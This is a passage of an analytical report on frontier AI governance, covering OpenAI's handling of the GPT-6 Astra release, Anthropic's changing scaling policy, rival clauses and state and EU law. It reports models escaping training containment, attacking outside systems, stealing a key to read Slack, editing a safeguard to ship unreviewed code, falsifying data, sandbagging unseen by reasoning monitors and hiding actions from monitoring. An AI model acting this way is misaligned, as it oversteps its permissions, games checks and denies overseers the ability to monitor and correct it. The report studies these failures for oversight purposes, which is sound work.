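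At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if marginal risk plays a major role in its argument, meaning that the company argues its rivals' models are already as dangerous as its own. This gives people outside management a veto over such reports. But someone first has to decide that marginal risk plays a major role, and a report can come out after customers have started using the models it covers.

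Both companies therefore give a lot of power over risk to the person who is also responsible for revenue. One argument for this is that a board can hold a chief executive to account, while an adviser with a veto but no responsibility for the business might block too much. It is then important to know when a chief executive overrules the advisers. OpenAI records its advisers' reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary of their recommendation, but it does not promise the public a similar summary.

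### The options

A developer can do more than release a model or withhold it. Each option deals with some risks and leaves others:

| Decision | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Misuse, as far as the safeguards hold | Jailbreaks, and unwanted actions in customers' systems |
| Limited access | Misuse by strangers | Stolen accounts, and misuse by approved users |
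| Delay | Time to test and repair | The whole risk, if nothing changes in the meantime |
| Internal use only | Misuse by the public | Sabotage and accidents inside the company |
| Halt to training | Escapes during training, and new dangerous abilities | Risks from versions that already exist |

Companies can combine these. OpenAI used nearly all of them for GPT-6 Astra in the space of a month.

### GPT-6 Astra, July to September 2026

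In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Astra, which was still in development, was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its framework, for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion the night before the announcement. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It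 also told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It had introduced an emergency rule that if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

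The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical and declared the company's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

The rating looks careful. In OpenAI's own test, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack on the official version in a total of 41 hours, without expert guidance. The security company Irregular also tested Astra, which succeeded against real browsers, phones and cloud databases, though not against fully hardened targets. A less careful company could have used that last result to argue for a lower rating.

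### What the framework required at Critical

OpenAI's framework has two main rules for a model at this level. The company must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must then sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development and after release. The table compares the framework's requirements and expectations with the public record at the time of release, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

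| In the framework | In the public record |
|---|---|
| Halt development until a Critical standard exists | Partial pauses, and an outline of new security requirements |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | A statement on 18 August that an update would come |
| Match each plausible route to harm with safeguards | Safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model |
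| Set a measure and a required level for each safeguard | Many measurements, but no required levels for the main safeguards |
| Assess the residual risk | A conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient, with no estimate of the risk |

Whether OpenAI obeyed the first rule depends on when the rule began to apply. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra throughout August under the stricter controls, so development never fully stopped. If the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability, the company broke the rule unless it already had a Critical standard. If the duty began with the formal rating on 1 September, the new requirements were already in place. The framework's text fits the later date somewhat better because it ties the halt to reaching the threshold. But that reading lets a company delay the halt by taking longer to decide on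 the rating.

The lack of a published standard for Critical safeguards is a bigger problem. The framework's examples of adequate safeguards are for High, the level below. OpenAI may well have had a Critical standard in its internal documents, but outsiders had nothing to compare Astra's safeguards with.

### The evidence on refusals and alignment

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on most of the safety tests in the card. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. On jailbreaks for high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol refused 5.8%.

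These comparisons probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's own score more credible. The test covered only the model, without the filters around it. Four outside companies attacked the model and its safeguards together and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

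The alignment results improved too:

- When another AI blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none.
- When it met a warning or a denied request, Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
- In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol attacked systems outside its task in about 55% of runs and Astra in none.
- In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

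The last result is the most useful, because the tasks came from real work, but it is also the least reassuring. Astra was flagged about once every 1,600 tasks, so a million similar tasks would produce more than 600 flags. In one flagged case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it edited a safeguard so that it could put unreviewed code into production.

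Outside testers were more cautious. The UK AI Security Institute simulated hard cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and the institute did not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

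Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Apollo had three days to test Astra, and in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to the card, saying that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

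### The fall in monitorability

A model's monitorability is how easily a monitor can detect misbehavior from the model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, mainly because its reasoning was shorter and left out more of the evidence. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI asked models to follow an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of medium length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

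Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning than Sol does. The UK institute found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people 31 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI then told the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakens the other ratings in the card, including the finding that Astra is below High for AI self-improvement, because they depend on Astra having tried to do well.

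Monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all the sabotage in most tests, and Astra showed no sign of hiding complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Most of the worst results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade detection. But in one test, just telling Astra about the monitor led it to write less, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks.

OpenAI replies that alignment matters most and that Astra is better aligned. But OpenAI measured some of that alignment by reading Astra's reasoning. In the simulation of coding tasks, the monitor raised fewer flags for Astra, which could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to have caught only 42% of Astra's for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely for a monitor that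 also sees actions, and the tests that counted only actions also favoured Astra. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Whether the record shows that OpenAI met its standard

Most of the published evidence compares Astra with Sol, which is not enough to show whether Astra was safe enough to release, because Astra is also more capable. In one set of 226 cyber challenges from Irregular, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, the expected harm is five times as high.

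If the company discovers that a model can undermine its safeguards, the framework also requires the case for those safeguards to hold despite that ability. OpenAI discovered such an ability in Astra and deserves credit for publishing the results in unusual detail. It responded by monitoring actions as well as reasoning, and by extending this monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. The monitoring runs while the model works, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI says that it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit", but does not specify the limit.

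OpenAI can fairly say that the full Safeguards Report contains details that would help attackers, and its framework allows it to publish a summary. That justifies leaving out successful jailbreaks, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out any assessment of the remaining risk, since Anthropic publishes at least a verbal rating in its risk reports. OpenAI also doesn't disclose in the card whether the Safety Advisory Group had reservations.

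The public record therefore shows a serious effort and a better-behaved model, but it does not show whether OpenAI met its standard for a Critical model.

### Slower releases

Anthropic had taken longer with its Mythos models. It opened Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners on 7 April 2026, and made a model in this class generally available in June, after building stronger filters. Access with fewer restrictions was still by invitation.

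OpenAI did something similar within a single launch. Everyone could use Astra, but at first only a few testers could use it for advanced cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that these limits also block legitimate defensive work. When asked to write code proving that a flaw is exploitable, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. For this kind of work, deciding who gets into the programme matters more than deciding to release the model.

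A slow release gives defenders a head start and the developer time to watch real use. It is worse at revealing rare failures, because a small group of users makes fewer requests. By the 3/n rule, even after 100,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 33,000. The developer also has to keep access limited, and contractors got hold of Mythos Preview despite the limits on access.

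OpenAI has since held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This makes OpenAI's other release decisions more informative. Outsiders learn nothing from an approval if the review process would approve any model, even a dangerous one. Holding a model back is some evidence that the process can stop a launch, although a company might also have commercial reasons to skip a version.

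### A review at each stage, and the September halt

As of November 2026, OpenAI requires safety reviews before each new stage, and the protections that matter most in them depend on the stage. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet know whether the model is aligned. As the model gains access to more systems and people, the safety argument has to rest more on alignment and controls on the product. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions made in these reviews, so its involvement seems optional at some stages.

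OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines for technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. This partly answers the complaint that AI developers start their safety cases only when the model is finished. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases, though a safety case for a training run has to cover a model whose abilities are still changing.

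The guidelines followed a second containment failure, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates to 20 September. A research model in training used a configuration error to get onto the internet and reached another company's chatbot. According to Business Today, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. TechSpot reports that the kill switch failed.

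OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape.

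OpenAI had its own AI agents try to break out of its training environment, which still had a few connections to outside services for purposes such as logging. The agents found flaws in almost all of these connections and gained some internet access through them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The company fixed the flaws it found and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

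Many of these flaws were presumably there on 28 August, when OpenAI judged the environment secure enough to restart its largest run. A review at each stage would not have helped if the reviewers had relied on the same mistaken view of the containment. In September, a second layer helped because it worked when the first one failed.

The second layer has also had weaknesses. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

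### Why internal deployment needs its own decision

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they were off as part of the testing procedure. A developer could therefore have a sound safety case for its public product and still cause serious harm from its own laboratory.

The two settings differ in several ways. For Heron, they might look like this:

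| | Inside the company | On sale |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A few thousand staff, and other AI agents | Millions of strangers |
| What Heron can reach | The company's code, model weights and monitoring systems | Whatever each customer connects |
| Safeguards | Often reduced for research | The full set |
| Main worry | Sabotage, escape and serious accidents | Misuse |
| Evidence at the time | Early tests of an unfinished model | Full tests, and months of internal use |

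The last row is the strongest reason for a separate decision. Internal use starts when the developer knows least about the model, so a review just before public release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. OpenAI tested whether Astra could secretly disable monitoring, move protected weights or start an unapproved version of a model. These are mainly dangers inside the company, and Astra sometimes avoided setting off the alert that pages the security team.

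OpenAI decided separately whether staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. The model first had to pass alignment tests that could block its deployment, then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also encrypted the model's files and monitored all its tool use. For the public launch, the company could then draw on what it had learned from internal use and on a version of the same monitoring system.

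Outsiders have much less chance to check a company's decision to use a model internally than its decision to release one. A public release has a date and a system card, and anyone can test the product, but a company can use a model internally for months before the public learns that it exists. A developer that holds a model back still has to decide whether its own staff and agents should keep using it. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, was doing research work although the company had no plan to sell it.

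OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. It might not cover an incident in which an internally deployed agent damaged an important system by mistake while fully visible to monitors.

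## Wording commitments so that they bind

OpenAI's framework is unclear about when the duty to halt begins, so nobody can say for certain whether the company broke its own rule by continuing to train Astra in August 2026. Better wording could have settled that in advance.

### The parts of a binding promise

A promise constrains a company only if other people could catch the company breaking it. For that it needs six parts. Here is how Heron's developer might word each of them badly and well:

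| Part | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger outsiders can observe | "If Heron becomes dangerous" | "If Heron passes half the tasks in a test that an outside body runs" |
| A required action | "We will take appropriate steps" | "We will stop training Heron and withdraw staff access" |
| A deadline | "Promptly" | "Within 48 hours of the result" |
| A named decision-maker | "The company" | "The head of safety, whom only the board can overrule, in writing" |
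| A cost for breach | None | "Customers may cancel their contracts and get their money back" |
| Limits on amendment | "We may update this policy" | "A looser rule takes effect after 90 days' notice, and never for a model already in training" |

Precision in the first four parts doesn't help much if the last two let the company break the promise without consequence or rewrite it as soon as it applies.

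Real promises rarely have all six parts. In the next table, the first two promises come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the third from OpenAI's 2025 framework, and the last from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

| Promise | Trigger | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular risk reports | The calendar | Publish a report with specified contents | Every three to six months |
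| Extra analysis of a riskier internal model | Anthropic determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed | Publish an analysis | 30 days after the determination |
| Halt at Critical | OpenAI finds that a model has reached the level | Halt development until a standard for safeguards exists | None stated |
| Stop building AI | Anthropic comes to believe that it can't build AI safely | Stop | None stated |

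Anyone can check whether the first promise was kept on time, but it only commits the company to publish something. Both promises to stop depend on what the company itself finds or believes. In the last case, thezvi sees no explanation, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, of why Amodei expects that he would notice if AI had become unsafe to build, and would then stop.

A deadline that runs from the company's own determination has a similar weakness. METR thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research by 15 July, and Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. On METR's view, a 30-day deadline could have started running nearly four months earlier.

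None of the four promises carries a stated penalty, but Anthropic makes breaches easier to discover. Its staff can report them anonymously, the board gets quarterly updates on the reports, and about once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures (not whether its decisions were safe). If a report turns out to be true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board and "may" tell the public.

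Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so it could loosen a rule the day before the rule would have applied.

Companies also tend to loosen precise rules, because breaches of them are easy to see. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. It extended the deadline to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. The lapses probably did little harm, as Anthropic concluded. But Anthropic also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility,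 and a more flexible policy will produce fewer recorded breaches whether or not the company behaves better.

### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

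| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | The promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A general argument about the model's abilities replaces preset tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans, industry recommendations and clauses about rivals replace the promise to pause |
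| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies its research threshold and states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A narrower research threshold, and a duty to disclose redactions |

Not all of the changes weakened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power. Version 3.3 raised the level of ability required to meet the novel-weapons threshold but lowered the level of damage required, from catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19 to ones comparable with it or worse.

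The timing of some changes is harder to defend. In May 2025, the month it first had to meet its security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and that a jailbreak would provide this more easily than a theft. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic itself decided that it justified the change, just as meeting the original standard was about to become a burden.

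Under version 3.4, Anthropic does not count the automated research threshold as crossed if AI tools only keep progress at its old rate, even if progress would have halved without them. AI would be having an enormous effect in that case, but the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. This wording is also defensible, though it was the third for the same threshold in five months.

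Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the largest change by putting the company's plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The two differ most at the threshold for automated research. There, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, including the developer's own chief executive and teams backed by leading states. Anthropic's own plan is a list of projects, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs, that a company could finish without being able to make that argument.

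Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing the method with bounties it had run since April. This goal is better worded than most of the binding promises because it has a date and a measure of success, but Anthropic itself still judges whether it has met the goal.

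### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 introduced three commitments about competitors, and version 3.4 keeps them. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold. The last two rows of the table are not in Anthropic's list, but they follow from it.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
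| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
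| At least one close competitor is careless | No delay |
| The evidence about competitors is unclear | No delay |

The fourth row describes a close race with a careless rival, which is probably when people would most want a careful company to have made a promise. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside its list, but outsiders cannot check whether it has considered a pause.

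The fifth row could apply often, because the second promise requires strong evidence about every close competitor. Suppose there are four, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, independently. The chance of getting it for all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

So the promise would fail to apply more than half the time, even though every competitor behaved well. Outside reviewers with good access could raise these odds, which is a practical reason to have them at every company.

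It is also unclear whether any of these promises is now in force. In the filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic said that it had not based its November determination "on what we have observed from current models". The promises refer to a highly capable *model*, so Anthropic could have met the threshold without yet having a model that counts. The same definition also matters for outside review, because Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted.

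### OpenAI's framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's first framework, the beta of December 2023, rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. A model that scored high in biology could therefore be deployed if filters brought its score down to medium, so a dangerous ability alone did not commit OpenAI to stop. A separate rule on security did use the score before safeguards.

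In April 2025, OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels and applied them to a model's abilities. It stopped scoring the risk that remained after safeguards and instead promised that safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This simplified the levels, but OpenAI no longer defined how low the remaining risk had to be.

The 2025 version also added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a rival. It resembles Anthropic's clauses, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed. If nobody can tell what rivals are doing, OpenAI's duty still applies, while Anthropic's promise to delay never takes effect. OpenAI's wording is stronger on this point, although the duty it preserves is vague.

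According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because the text, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, it approved Astra under that same text.

A more precise rule in the same announcement now requires OpenAI's new monitoring in all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated that model. Using a known model as the threshold removes some of the guesswork, though OpenAI still decides which models are as capable as Sol.

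### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have also written conditions into their commitments that would let them drop them. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify what evidence it would need to conclude that they had not.

Meta's framework of the same month had a firmer rule. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if it could not reduce the risk. But the word "uniquely" makes the rule depend on what rivals offer. Once another company offers a model with the same dangerous ability, the rule no longer covers Meta's model. According to the Future of Life Institute, both companies are among the four that have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

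xAI used numbers in its August 2025 framework. A model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and had to lie in fewer than half the cases on a public test of honesty. Outsiders can run a public test themselves, so this is a better trigger than most. However, a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. An observable trigger is of little use if the company sets it where it will rarely apply.

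### The case for letting a promise bend

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company keeps a promise to pause while others continue, the total risk from all developers increases. The companies with the weakest protections then determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's models pose a 2% risk of catastrophe this year and a careless rival's pose 4%. Suppose also that a pause would cut the risk from the careful developer's models to 0.5%.

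| | Careful developer | Careless rival | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Pause, and the rival speeds up a lot | 0.5% | 6% | 6.5% |
| Pause, and the rival speeds up a little | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |

Pausing alone does harm in the second row and helps in the third. Anyone who makes an unconditional promise to pause has to be confident that the third row will describe their situation whenever the promise applies.

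Anthropic says its early thresholds, written in 2023 when language models were mostly chat interfaces, were partly guesses. Its models later came close to some thresholds, and nobody could establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, even a laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models are available by the time such a trial ends.

Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and judged that reaching it is "currently not possible" and probably requires help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy and preferred to admit the problem before reaching the higher levels. If it would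 otherwise have kept an impressive promise and then broken it when it fell due, changing the text early was more honest.

### The case against

thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Somebody who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to pause cannot take back the work they have done since. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document. Still, few people would expect a power to update the details to extend to removing the central promise.

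Anthropic also expected competition. It had strong rivals in 2023, and by its own account it recognised then that it might be unable to achieve the later safeguards alone. It hoped that governments would have stepped in by the time it needed those safeguards. When they did not, its original promise committed it to a pause, possibly a long one.

The uncertainty about thresholds supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. If a threshold is in the wrong place, the company can move it and keep the duty to stop at the new one.

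A rule with an exception for competition also fails when it is most needed. A company with no close rivals loses little by delaying a model, so it hardly needs a promise to do so. The promise matters when stopping would lose the company customers and market share, but that is also when a clause about rivals lets it continue. If every developer has such a clause, each can cite the others as its reason to continue.

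There is some evidence of how delaying alone affects a developer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is highly critical of Anthropic, reports that Amodei said holding back Mythos from February to June probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still remained one of the leaders. When it announced in November that it had postponed training its next model, its shares rose by about 7%, though index funds were due to buy the stock that day. A company in Anthropic's position therefore seems able to withstand delays of weeks or a few months. We can infer much less about a delay of a year or two.

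A company could compromise by promising to pause for a fixed period, such as three months, whatever its rivals did. It could then resume only if it published its evidence about its rivals and people outside management agreed. This would limit the advantage a careless rival could gain.

### Calls for shared limits

If pausing alone is too risky, developers could slow down together. Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might need a way to coordinate this. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company thought the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

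In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded outside evaluators. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the United States would seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought action was urgent because AI was speeding up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

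The November essay set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Developers would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
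- Every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei proposes no values.

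These proposals include much of what the companies' own promises lack, such as a decision-maker outside the company and the power to compel compliance. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger everyone. thezvi agrees with much of this but doubts that the rules would constrain developers, because a developer that wanted to could game a required risk report.

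Anthropic's own steps are weaker. Its waiting period is only 14 days, though that could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and that nobody outside the company saw the original date of the training run it postponed.

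The length of the wait matters a good deal. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, about one every month or two. At that pace, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of capability research for a quarter to a half of its time as the newest model. With a 60- to 90-day wait, one or two newer models might exist before researchers could use a given model, if each improved enough for the rule to apply.

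On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI also called for shared limits that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing capability thresholds. Anthropic made a similar promise on its own in 2023, but the shared limits would bind its rivals too.

Some critics of Amodei's call for an AI slowdown object to the industry leading it, and others think slowing down is not enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei runs the company that was winning the race. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states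 might build such systems first.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported the September call. It does not list Meta as a supporter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with the call. Trump's opposition is a serious obstacle because, as Amodei acknowledges, some of the coordination he wants between companies is legally difficult without government support. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would join only at the third step, and only if their government agreed.

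## What the law requires developers to show

Amodei wants regulators to be able to block a dangerous model before its release. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither gives a regulator that power. The laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents, but not to show anyone that a model is safe enough. The European Union requires more of developers, who must reduce the most serious risks from their models. Those that follow the EU's code of practice must also explain to a regulator why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, though they can launch without the regulator's approval.

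| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same companies | Providers of models with systemic risk, by default those above 10^25 operations |
| What they write | A framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of the risk from internal use | A framework and model reports with the same contents | A framework, and a model report that justifies the decision to go ahead |
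| When the model report is due | By release | By release | By release, with a possible short extension |
| Who reads it | The public. A state office gets the internal-use summaries | The public, with a new state office to oversee the law | The EU's AI Office. The public may get a summary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
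| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Must the developer show that the model is safe enough? | No | No | Partly, by criteria it sets itself |

### California

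SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the company sets capability thresholds, reviews its safeguards before a release, uses outside assessors, and manages the risk from internal use. The company must describe its approach to each subject, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. Heron's developer could choose a very high threshold for biology and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it.

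The Act covers smaller disasters than some companies' own policies do. Its threshold for a "catastrophic risk" is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at harm to thousands of people.

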